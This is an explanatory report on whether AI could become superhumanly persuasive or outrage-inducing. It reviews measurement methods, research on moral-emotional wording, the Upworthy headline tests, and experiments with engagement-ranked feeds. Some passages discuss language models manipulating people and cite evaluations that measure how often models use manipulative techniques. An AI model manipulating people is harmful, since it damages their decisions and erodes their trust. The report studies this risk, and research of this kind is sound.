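# How far can AI push outrage and persuasion beyond human level?

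## What is being asked, and how returns to persuasion are measured

Persuasion is the attempt to shape what other people believe or do by communicating with them. Political parties, advertisers, preachers and charities have always done it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this work. They can write arguments on request, answer objections, and hold a separate conversation with each of a million people. Some forecasters expect AI to become far better than any person at changing minds and at setting people against each other. Others think people are hard to persuade, whether the persuader is a human or an AI, and that extra skill soon stops helping.

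Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave the first view its best-known form in a social media post of 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people at general intelligence, and thought this might have "some very strange outcomes". He gave no date and no way to test whether the prediction had come true. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman described a subtler version of the worry. If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, it might gradually convince people of something without anyone intending it. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried, saying, "As a professor, I find people pretty hard to persuade,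 actually."

The extreme case people imagine comes from fiction. In October 2018 the blogger Scott Alexander published a short story, "Sort by Controversial", named after a feature of the discussion site Reddit that lists the posts readers disagree on most. In the story, a company trains a program on Reddit comments to predict controversy, then has it write controversial statements. The staff try one on themselves. In the extract reprinted by the website Boing Boing, the statement is about how to build the company's software. Two programmers find it so obviously right that they had assumed it was already the plan, the other two find it idiotic, and within minutes all four are fighting. Readers of the story now call such a sentence a scissor statement, which the forum page *Scissors Statements* defines as one selected to cause "incendiary disagreements".

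The program in the story does two things. It ranks existing comments by how sharply they divide readers, which is an ordinary prediction task. It also writes sentences more divisive than any existing comment, which requires that such sentences exist for any group and that a program can find them by studying milder disputes. Much of the disagreement about AI and outrage is about that second step.

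Researchers who study elections and the media take the other side. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that voters interpret new messages through party loyalty, often formed early in life, and are also influenced by their circumstances and social ties. They think people do adjust their views towards new information, but only slightly and seldom permanently. They suspect that alarm about AI partly reflects the "third-person effect", the habit of thinking other people more gullible than oneself. Political scientists use the term "minimal effects" for the related finding that most campaign messages change few votes.

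Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, describes three rough tiers of human ability: the median person, the median professional at their own job, and the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. Superhuman persuasion means being clearly better than the best humans. It does not require hypnosis, or sentences that hijack the mind as malicious code hijacks a computer, so the scissor statement goes well beyond what the term requires. Whether there is much room above the best humans is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think trained people are already near the limit, while a reply, *AI is not normal technology*, treats that as a prediction that is becoming outdated.

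### Four outcomes that are easy to run together

A message can make people angry, hold their attention, change what they believe or change what they do. Succeeding at one is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. For example, a post may enrage a million readers without changing their beliefs, because they already agreed with it. A dull leaflet may shift some opinions even if nobody shares it.

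Outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, usually with a wish to blame or punish someone. Researchers measure it in at least two ways, which can give different results. They can ask people what they feel, or count the signs of anger in what people write, by hand or with software trained to recognise it. A study of Twitter users, *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being...*, leaves open whether people who express outrage online feel it or perform it to win a response. One way to check is to ask the writers, as Brady, Luo and colleagues did in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*. They questioned Twitter users about their own outrage in real time and compared the answers with what observers read into the same messages. The writer's anger is also distinct from the reader's. Ragebait, for instance, is content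 meant to provoke anger, but it can be calmly worded. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of ragebait on Japanese X, notes that earlier research mostly examined the emotion a post expresses, or its consequences, and not whether the post was designed to elicit anger.

Attention is the easiest of the four to count because platforms already log clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent, which are usually called engagement. The figures are exact, but we can learn little from them about why somebody responded, since a share counts the same whether the person admires the post or is mocking it.

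To measure belief, researchers ask people to rate their position on a scale, commonly from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). People give up nothing by answering. A changed answer may reflect a lasting change of mind or politeness towards whoever has just made the argument. Asking again some weeks later helps to tell these apart.

Most persuaders want to change what people do, which is the hardest outcome to observe. Ballots are secret, so studies of voting often rely on people's stated intentions or on public records of who turned out. In the laboratory, researchers offer participants small real choices. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) first ask participants for their final view and then give them two tasks, one a commitment in principle and the other a commitment of money. Narayanan and Kapoor object that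 the stakes were too low in an earlier evaluation of AI models, where the persuasion tests cost subjects nothing, or at most a £20 bonus given up to charity, which people do voluntarily all the time. Getting people to act against their own interest is harder, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI covers only that kind of persuasion.

### Persuasion and manipulation

None of this covers how a message persuades. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses persuasion as the umbrella term for influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist, which excludes threats of violence. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the quality of the person's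 decision. Lying is one form of manipulation, but a manipulator can also get someone to do something by playing on their loneliness, without causing any false belief.

The distinction concerns the method of persuasion, so good arguments can still lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person whom good arguments persuade to serve a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. They also concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

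Writers also define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines it as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats deception as separate. Linch uses the word for a range of skills that includes lying, emotional pressure and changing what people expect everyone else to do. Someone who fears "superhuman persuasion" in Linch's sense and someone who doubts it in Narayanan and Kapoor's could therefore both be right.

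Measuring opinion change does not show which method caused it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure separately how often the model uses manipulative techniques and how far people's beliefs and behaviour move. They call the second measure persuasive efficacy, since honest argument may have caused some or all of the movement.

### What a persuasive effect is

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a tax on sugary drinks. She recruits 2,000 people and randomly assigns them to two groups. The first group talks to a chatbot that argues for the tax. The second, the control group, talks to a chatbot about gardening. Afterwards everyone rates the tax from 0 to 100. The first group averages 54 and the control group 50, so the persuasive effect is 4 percentage points (pp), where one pp is one point on the rating scale.

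A control group is needed because opinions can change without the chatbot's arguments. Suppose both groups averaged 48 at the start, and a news report about diabetes came out during the week. If the people who discussed the tax rose by 6 points and the control group rose by 2, the chatbot's effect is the 4-point difference. Random assignment makes this comparison fair because, with enough people, it spreads young people, stubborn people and lemonade drinkers about evenly across the two groups.

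The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues have theirs read information cards that lean towards one side of the question, while the other groups talk to a chatbot that also argues for one side. This measures how much more persuasive a conversation is than slanted cards, and the difference will tend to be smaller than if the control group had read nothing.

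When the outcome is measured on a scale, an effect of 4 pp is an average change. Everyone may have moved by 4 points, or one person in ten by 40, so it does not mean that 4% of people changed sides. When the outcome is a yes or a no, the effect is a difference in shares of people. If 12% of one group sign a petition and 10% of the other, the effect is 2 pp. An advertiser could describe the same result as a 20% increase, so a large percentage can mislead when it is given without its base.

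An average can also hide the division that a scissor statement is supposed to cause. If a sentence pushes half of its readers up by 20 points and the other half down by 20, its average persuasive effect is zero. To detect the division, a researcher would have to look at how far apart the answers are, or ask people how they feel about those on the other side.

Any such figure has some error due to chance. If individual answers typically lie about 30 points from the average (a standard deviation of 30), then with 1,000 people in each group the margin of error is roughly 2.6 pp either way, and the true effect in the example could plausibly be anything from 1.4 to 6.6 pp. Comparing two AI models takes more people, because the difference between them is likely to be smaller than the difference between either one and no persuasion attempt. Small experiments can therefore show that a chatbot persuades,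 but seldom that a newer one persuades better. Measuring the difference between two models to within 1 pp would take about 7,000 people per model.

### Steep and saturating returns

Returns to capability are the persuasive effect gained from each further step in a persuader's model size, training, data or skill. They are steep if each step adds at least as much as the one before, such as 5 percentage points, then 10, then 20. Returns saturate if these gains shrink until further steps add almost nothing. For example, if the total effect runs 5, 7, 8, 8.5 points and each gain is always half the last, the total will never exceed 9.

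Between these lies a pattern that is easy to misread. Researchers often plot results against the logarithm of the computing power used to train a model, so that each equal distance along the axis stands for a tenfold increase. A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress. Take a line on which every tenfold increase adds 1 pp:

| Computing power (first model = 1) | Persuasive effect | Extra computing power for the last point gained |
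|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 pp | – |
| 10 | 6 pp | 9 |
| 100 | 7 pp | 90 |
| 1,000 | 8 pp | 900 |

Each additional percentage point takes ten times as much computing power as the last. On the same trend, a developer would need ten billion times the computing power of the first model to reach 15 percentage points. The gain is therefore constant when measured per tenfold increase in computing power, but falls sharply when measured per unit.

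If developers can multiply their computing power by ten every few years, though, the line implies a steady gain of 1 percentage point each time, for as long as they can keep that up. Increasing model size is also only one way to make AI more persuasive. Returns to size could level off while post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, still produces large gains.

A curve can flatten for reasons unrelated to the persuader's ability. The scale stops at 100, so if the control group already averages 90, no argument can have an effect above 10 pp. The people who remain unpersuaded may be those whom no argument would move. Or every model may have had the same ten minutes of conversation, which was too short for it to use its full ability. A flat curve is therefore evidence of a limit under those conditions, and finding the cause requires further experiments.

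### From one conversation to a population

Even a large effect on the people who hear a message may amount to little across a country. A simple piece of accounting connects the two:

shift in a population = (share reached × effect per contact × share of the effect that lasts) − what opponents undo

If a campaign's chatbot reaches 20% of voters and moves them by 5 percentage points (pp) on average, and 40% of the effect survives until election day, the shift across all voters is 0.2 × 5 × 0.4 = 0.4 pp. If the other side's campaign offsets 0.3 pp of that, the net shift is 0.1 pp.

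If the chatbot's skill doubles, so that each contact has an effect of 10 pp, the gross shift becomes 0.8 pp and the net shift 0.5 pp, five times what it was. When the two sides are nearly equal, an advantage that only one side has can greatly increase the net shift. If the opponents get the same chatbot and their effect also doubles, the net shift is 0.2 pp.

Simon expects the share of people reached to be the main obstacle, because persuasiveness is "the 'easy' part" and getting someone's attention is difficult. Experiments mostly avoid that difficulty by paying people to take part. This also means that multiplying the share reached by the effect measured in an experiment is not always safe. The calculation needs the effect on the people actually reached, and those who would choose to talk politics with a chatbot may be easier or harder to persuade than paid participants.

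With outrage, the factors affect each other, because angry readers share a message and so increase its reach. Opponents may not reduce the message's effect, since their angry replies can add to the quarrel, which helps anyone who wanted to cause one.

For belief and votes, the effect per contact is multiplied by the share of people reached and the share of the effect that lasts, so a low value for either share strictly limits the total. A chatbot three times as persuasive as the one above, at 15 pp per contact, might well be superhuman at conversation. But if only 2% of voters talk to it and the same 40% of the effect lasts, it moves the electorate by 0.12 pp, before counting any response from the other side.

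## Moral-emotional wording on Twitter and in headline tests

Angry readers can extend a message's reach by sharing it. Much of the research on this uses Twitter (now X), where users can retweet a message to their own followers. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) examined whether tweets with more moral and emotional words got more retweets, using 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change.

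### Counting words in tweets

The researchers started from two existing word lists, one moral and one emotional. Of the words on these lists, 329 were only on the moral list (such as "duty"), 819 were only on the emotional list (such as "fear"), and 159 were on both (such as "hate"). The words on both lists are the moral-emotional words. The researchers used software to count each kind of word in every tweet. They then used a regression to estimate how the expected number of retweets changed with each extra word, after allowing for the author's number of followers, whether the account was verified, and whether the tweet carried a link, picture or video.

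The results are rate ratios. A ratio of 1.00 means that an extra word makes no difference, and 1.20 means 20% more retweets.

| Issue | Tweets | Each purely moral word | Each purely emotional word | Each moral-emotional word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Climate change | 413,611 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.24 |

On average, each moral-emotional word went with 20% more retweets (a ratio of 1.20), a pattern Brady and colleagues named moral contagion. The word list includes "compassion" as well as "kill", so the finding is not only about outrage. On same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word went with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer, at a time when most people tweeting about the subject were celebrating. On climate change, the increase came from negative words. Anger, analyzed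 separately, went with more sharing on climate change and less on same-sex marriage. Sadness was the only emotion with a consistent association across all three issues, and it went with less sharing.

They also estimated each user's politics from the accounts that user followed, and counted retweets from the tweeter's own side and the other side separately. The ratio for each moral-emotional word was about 20% higher for same-side retweets on gun control and 34% higher on climate change, with no clear difference on same-sex marriage. The gun-control result was barely statistically significant. If the pattern is real, moral-emotional wording mainly helps a message reach people who already agree with it.

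### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reran Brady and colleagues' analysis on the original data and got the same results. They then applied it to six other collections totaling 380,471 tweets. Each moral-emotional word went with 15% more sharing in tweets about COVID-19 and 28% more in tweets about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election, but 9% less in tweets about #MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment. The other three collections showed no clear relationship. When Burton and colleagues added the original study's controls, the COVID-19 increase fell to 1%, while the Mueller increase barely changed.

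The three null results are weaker evidence against moral contagion than they seem. Each comes from a collection of fewer than 10,000 tweets. For the Women's March, the plausible range ran from 0.77 to 1.38, which includes the original estimate of 1.20. The 2016 election collection contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it could not show how popular tweets differ from ignored ones. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss because it is based on 151,035 tweets.

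Burton and colleagues then ran a deliberately absurd test. They counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet and used that count in the same kind of regression. They found "XYZ contagion" in four of the six collections, with ratios between 1.01 and 1.13 per letter. When each was the only predictor, the letter count predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words in five of the six collections.

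Presumably nobody retweets a message because it contains the letter Y, but longer tweets contain more of every letter, so the number of Ys may reflect length or something related to length. A count of moral-emotional words may do the same. News events can also create a false link. After a mass shooting, people use words like "murder" more often and are also more eager to retweet anything about the shooting, so moral-emotional words and retweets rise together even if the wording has no effect. With 150,000 tweets, even a slight accidental association will pass a significance test.

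The result also depends on the analyst's choices. Most tweets get no retweets and a very few get tens of thousands, so it matters whether the analyst drops the ten, hundred or thousand most-shared tweets, and there is no rule for choosing among these cutoffs. Burton and colleagues ran up to 40 defensible versions of the moral contagion analysis on each of their three largest collections. The association was positive, negative or absent, depending on the collection and the version. They objected to inferring a cause from tweets alone, but they did not conclude that moral contagion is a myth, and they noted that laboratory work seems to support it.

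Crude measurement may be part of the problem. Burton and colleagues found that the word lists matched human judgements of moral content well in #MeToo tweets but hardly better than chance in a set of hate-speech messages. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) instead used a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to judge moral content. They found that moral content was shared more in seven of the nine collections from the two earlier studies, with ratios as high as 3.73.

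Those large ratios are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they are for moral content after allowing for moral-emotional words. The word-list figures beside them also mix two kinds of result. For gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, they match the 2017 results for purely moral words, while for COVID-19, #MeToo and the Mueller report, they match Burton and colleagues' results for moral-emotional words. The model agreed with human labels on 72% of tweets, only slightly better than the lists' 68 to 70%. The project is unfinished, and so far it gives some reason to think that word lists understate the association, but no good estimate of by how much.

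### The replication, and what happens with five words

Two of the original researchers, William Brady and Jay Van Bavel, repeated the 2017 study with new colleagues in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They fixed their analysis plan in advance and found a ratio of 1.15 in 849,266 new observations. They also pooled all the data they could find, 4,821,006 observations from 27 studies by five laboratories. FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the pooled ratio as 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.20. The first study's ratio of 1.20 is at the top of that interval. The pattern also appeared when the researchers measured moral-emotional content with a language model, GPT-3.5, instead of the word lists.

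The pooled result establishes that the association exists on average and is smaller than the first study suggested. A single topic can still go the other way, as #MeToo did, because the interval describes the average across studies. Pooling does little to show whether the wording is the cause. More data reduces random error, but if people who use moral-emotional words tend to have more partisan and eager followers, that bias could be present in all 27 studies, and pooling would not remove it.

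If the ratio is causal, though, five moral-emotional words would give a tweet 1.13⁵ ≈ 1.84 times as many shares as the same tweet with none. The uncertainty compounds too, so the confidence interval for five words runs from 1.34 to 2.49 times. A tweet that would have got 100 retweets with no such words would get 113 with one, then 128, 144, 163 and 184 with two to five. Each word adds more retweets than the last.

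The steepness, however, comes from the type of regression, which gives every additional word the same percentage effect, whether it is the first or the fifteenth. The researchers therefore assumed the compounding rather than discovering it. Twitter's limit at the time of the 2017 study was 140 characters, or roughly 25 words. According to the formula, a tweet made up of 25 moral-emotional words should spread 21 times as far as one with none. But few people would share such a tweet, because it would be a string of abuse and praise with no subject.

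Long before that point, each moral word takes up room the author needs to say what happened and who did it. In *Overuse of Moral Language Dampens Content Engagement on Social Media*, Candia, Atari and colleagues (2022) looked for such a turning point on mainstream and extremist platforms. Engagement rose with the number of moral words but fell markedly once the ratio of moral to other words passed a threshold, an effect they call the "moral penalty". They also found no sign that moral-emotional words did better than moral words in general, which contradicts the main finding of the 2017 study.

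Two further limits apply even below the threshold. First, around 70% of the tweets in the 2017 study got no retweets, and multiplying a very small expected count by 1.84 adds little, such as raising it from half a retweet to about one. Second, the ratio measures a tweet's advantage over competing tweets. If everyone added five moral-emotional words, readers would not have 84% more time for retweeting, so much of the advantage would cancel out.

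### The Upworthy headline experiments

Better evidence on cause comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 and famous for headlines designed to go viral. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed each visitor one of the most promising, chosen at random, and recorded which got the most clicks. Upworthy later gave its records to researchers, and Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used them in *Negativity drives online news consumption* to test whether negative words attract readers. They set their hypotheses before receiving the main part of the data. After filtering, they had 12,448 experiments with 53,699 headlines, which visitors had seen 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times.

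Within each experiment, all the headlines led to the same story, so the news itself cannot explain a difference in clicks, as it can on Twitter. But Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, so a headline containing "awful" may also be more specific or more intriguing than the others. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but they could not adjust for every difference between headlines.

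In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 people who see the headline.

Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would all attract clicks, but only sad words did. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of sad words raised the odds of a click by 0.7%, while the same increase in fearful words lowered them by 0.7% and in joyful words by 0.9%. For anger the estimate was zero, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.3% to +0.2%. This interval was slightly too wide to meet the strict standard the researchers had set for declaring an effect absent, but it was narrow enough to rule out an effect as large as the one for sadness.

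However, in an exploratory analysis of 24 blended emotions, Robertson and colleagues found that several were associated with more clicks, including "outrage", defined there as a mixture of anger and surprise. They had made no prediction about outrage, and with 24 blends tested, some will show an association by chance.

Moral words did worse than angry ones. A typical increase in the proportion of moral words lowered the odds of a click by 2.4%, while an increase of the same size for negative words raised them by 1.5%. Negative words also helped less when a headline used moral words. This is close to the opposite of the Twitter result. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because clicking is private, whereas sharing tells other people something about the sharer, so a person may pass on an indignant post that they would not have chosen to read alone.

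Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, reports that a caching problem probably stopped visitors from getting headlines at random between June 2013 and January 2014, which casts doubt on 22% of the tests. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. A second team compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and also found that negative words raise clicks, and its results held up too.

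The gaps between headlines were much larger than the effect of any one word. In one experiment, about a girl's answers to questions on cartoon children, the best headline ("I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me") got a click rate of 1.10% and the worst got 0.66%, though both contained a negative word. Some of that gap is luck, since a typical headline got only about 50 clicks. The rest must come from things that word lists miss, and a better writer, human or machine, might find more of them. But Upworthy's gains seem to have shrunk over time. Its later headlines got far fewer clicks than its early ones, and Robertson and colleagues think that readers may have tired of the style.

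### Naming the other party

Mentioning political opponents seems to matter more for sharing than using moral-emotional words. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the poster's political opponents, such as politicians' names or labels like "left-wing". Each such word was associated with 67% higher odds of a share or retweet on average, with a range of 35 to 57% for news outlets and 65 to 180% for members of Congress. In the same posts, each moral-emotional word was associated with only 5 to 17% more sharing.

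The researchers counted mentions of opponents, which need not be hostile, although the paper's title refers to animosity. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet only announced that President Trump had been impeached. Readers' reactions are better evidence of hostility. On Facebook, each word about opponents was associated with 3.3 times as many "angry" reactions for liberal outlets and 1.8 times as many for conservative ones. It was also associated with 2.9 and 2.5 times as many laughing reactions, respectively, so mockery may drive sharing as much as anger does. These data are also observational, and a politician's opponents get mentioned most when they have just done something newsworthy.

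The advantage also varies with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* covers posts by partisan accounts around the attempted assassination of Donald Trump on 13 July 2024 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race eight days later. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive immediately after each side's leadership came under threat.

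### From sharing to signing

In recent experiments that varied the wording directly, Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found that moral-emotional expressions make people more likely to say they would share a message, and that strong partisans are the most willing to do so. Other people see those who share these messages as more loyal to their party, but also as less open-minded and less worth talking to across party lines. That fits the idea that sharing is partly a public display of loyalty. Saying you would share a message takes no effort, though, and people may not follow through.

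The moral words also have to suit the audience. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes a randomised test in which liberals were less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights when it used conservative moral language, appealing to the sanctity of the family, social order and purity.

*Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study by the psychologist Stefan Leach and colleagues that measured signatures as well as sharing. They gathered 1.2 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 Change.org petitions, and used software trained to recognise moral outrage, which measures the emotion more directly than a list of 159 words. Petitions whose posts expressed more outrage got more likes and reposts, but not more signatures. Among petitions that had spread equally far, those with more outrage had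 slightly fewer signatures. More people saw the outraged appeals, but a smaller share of them seem to have signed. Leach suggests that expressing outrage may satisfy people enough that they don't go on to sign. Alternatively, people may post most angrily about causes that would have struggled to attract signatures anyway. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

The evidence on angry and moral wording is therefore about how widely messages spread. Brady and colleagues wrote in 2017 that researchers still needed to test whether seeing such language changes attitudes or behaviour.

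## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

Billions of people use social media platforms that choose and order posts largely by how likely users are to respond to them. This probably makes feed ranking the largest system ever built for winning attention. Researchers can also alter these feeds to test whether angry posts change the people who see them.

### How a feed orders posts

In a chronological feed, users see posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. In a ranked feed, the software first collects candidate posts, which on X include posts from accounts the user does not follow. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. In April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten such responses, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in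 *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The software then multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a share × chance of a share) + …

Suppose a company gives a like a weight of 1, a share 5 and a reply 10, and the software is comparing two posts for one user:

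| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.225 |
| A post accusing a politician of cruelty | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.55 |

The feed ranks the accusation first, although the user is only half as likely to like it. Nothing in the formula refers to anger. The company may have given replies a high weight because it wants conversations, and the model has learned from past data that this user replies to accusations. The formula counts a furious reply as much as a friendly one. Companies also test new versions of the ranking on some of their users and keep those that bring people back. A long series of such decisions can therefore increase outrage, even if none of them was about outrage. If users mostly replied to baby photos, the same process would show them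 more baby photos.

Unlike the program in "Sort by Controversial", a feed can't show a post that nobody has written, which limits what better ranking can achieve. If the power of posts to provoke a particular reader follows a bell curve, and the software can identify the most provocative one perfectly, the best of 10 posts will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.5 above it, the best of 1,000 3.2, and the best of 10,000 3.9. Each tenfold increase in the pool adds less than the one before. Extremely provocative posts may be more common than a bell curve predicts, in which case a larger pool would help more. The feed will also have more provocative posts to choose from if people learn to write them.

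### How much angrier the selected posts are

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with 806 users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. The increases for sadness and anxiety were about half that size. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average political tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 77% of those in the chronological one. Readers' own anger at political tweets rose by 0.37 standard deviations, about half the increase in the anger the tweets expressed. The ranked tweets also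 contained more hostility towards political opponents, and readers felt worse about their opponents after reading them.

Participants also rated whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred those from the chronological feed, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. The algorithm seems to have been good at finding political tweets that people respond to but would rather not have seen.

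Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by what people said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed roughly the same, so people apparently objected to hostility when it was aimed at them. The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with millions of posts might find some from the other side that readers would welcome.

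Ranking also promotes more than outrage. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that several hundred users would each see in X's chronological and ranked feeds in 2023. Entertainment accounts supplied 42% of posts in the chronological feed and 52% in the ranked one, while the share of political posts rose only from 47% to 50%. The sources changed more, with posts from news organisations falling from 27% of the feed to 11% and posts from political activists rising from 22% to 27%.

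### Facebook's experiments

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an early experiment that Facebook ran on the feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. Facebook hid some positive posts from one set of users and some negative posts from another, while control groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

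People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. None of these differences was larger than 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers only counted words in people's posts, so they could not tell whether users' moods had changed or users had just matched the tone around them. Hiding positive posts also made people write 3.3% less, and hiding negative posts made them write 0.3% less. On this evidence, a company that wants its users to post a lot has some reason to keep emotional posts in the feed, mainly positive ones.

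The participants had not knowingly agreed to take part. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent.

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). These users then spent much less time on both platforms, so ranking had clearly helped hold their attention. But surveys up to three months after the start detected no change in their political attitudes or their hostility towards the other party. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* describes companion experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded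 sources, which also left attitudes unchanged.

These results are good evidence that switching off the ranking for a few months does not undo polarisation. They are weaker evidence about outrage, because the chronological feed changed several things at once. Guess and colleagues found that it reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, so any benefit from seeing fewer insults may have been offset by seeing more politics.

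### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching a ranked feed off might not reverse the effects of switching it on. A person who has used a ranked feed for years may already follow the accounts it recommended, and will keep seeing their posts after switching to a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to one feed or the other for seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment could test switching the ranking on as well as off.

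Switching it off had no detectable effect on political opinions. Switching it on moved them in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one were:

- 4.7 pp more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 pp more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
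- 7.4 pp less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky

The ranked feed favoured conservative posts, and people who moved to it started following more conservative activists. If they had switched back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not moved. Changes in whom people follow could explain why switching the ranking off did so little, both here and on Facebook.

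Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed to begin with. The chronological users had chosen that setting, and they were older and more educated than the rest. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The part of the experiment that found effects included only 1,206 people, and the margins of error are wide. The effect on policy priorities could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 percentage points.

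Opinions on the news changed but hostility between the parties did not, so a feed can apparently shift people's beliefs without making them dislike each other more.

### Removing hostile posts

Other researchers left the ranking in place and moved only the hostile posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. After three days with normal feeds, one group had these posts pushed far down for a week, which cut exposure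 by 91%. Another group saw 23% more of them. Each group was compared with its own control group.

Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Short surveys inside the feed also asked people how angry they felt at that moment. On a 100-point scale, anger fell by 5.1 points in the first group and rose by 5.1 in the second. These results are the clearest evidence that hostile posts, and not some other feature of a ranked feed, change how people feel.

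The two effects were about equal, although the cut in exposure was four times as large as the increase. One possible explanation is that the first few hostile posts do most of the harm. But the added posts also differed from those removed, because the researchers chose the added posts from other participants' feeds to match the reader's political views. Chance could also explain the pattern, since either effect could plausibly have been close to zero or more than 4 degrees.

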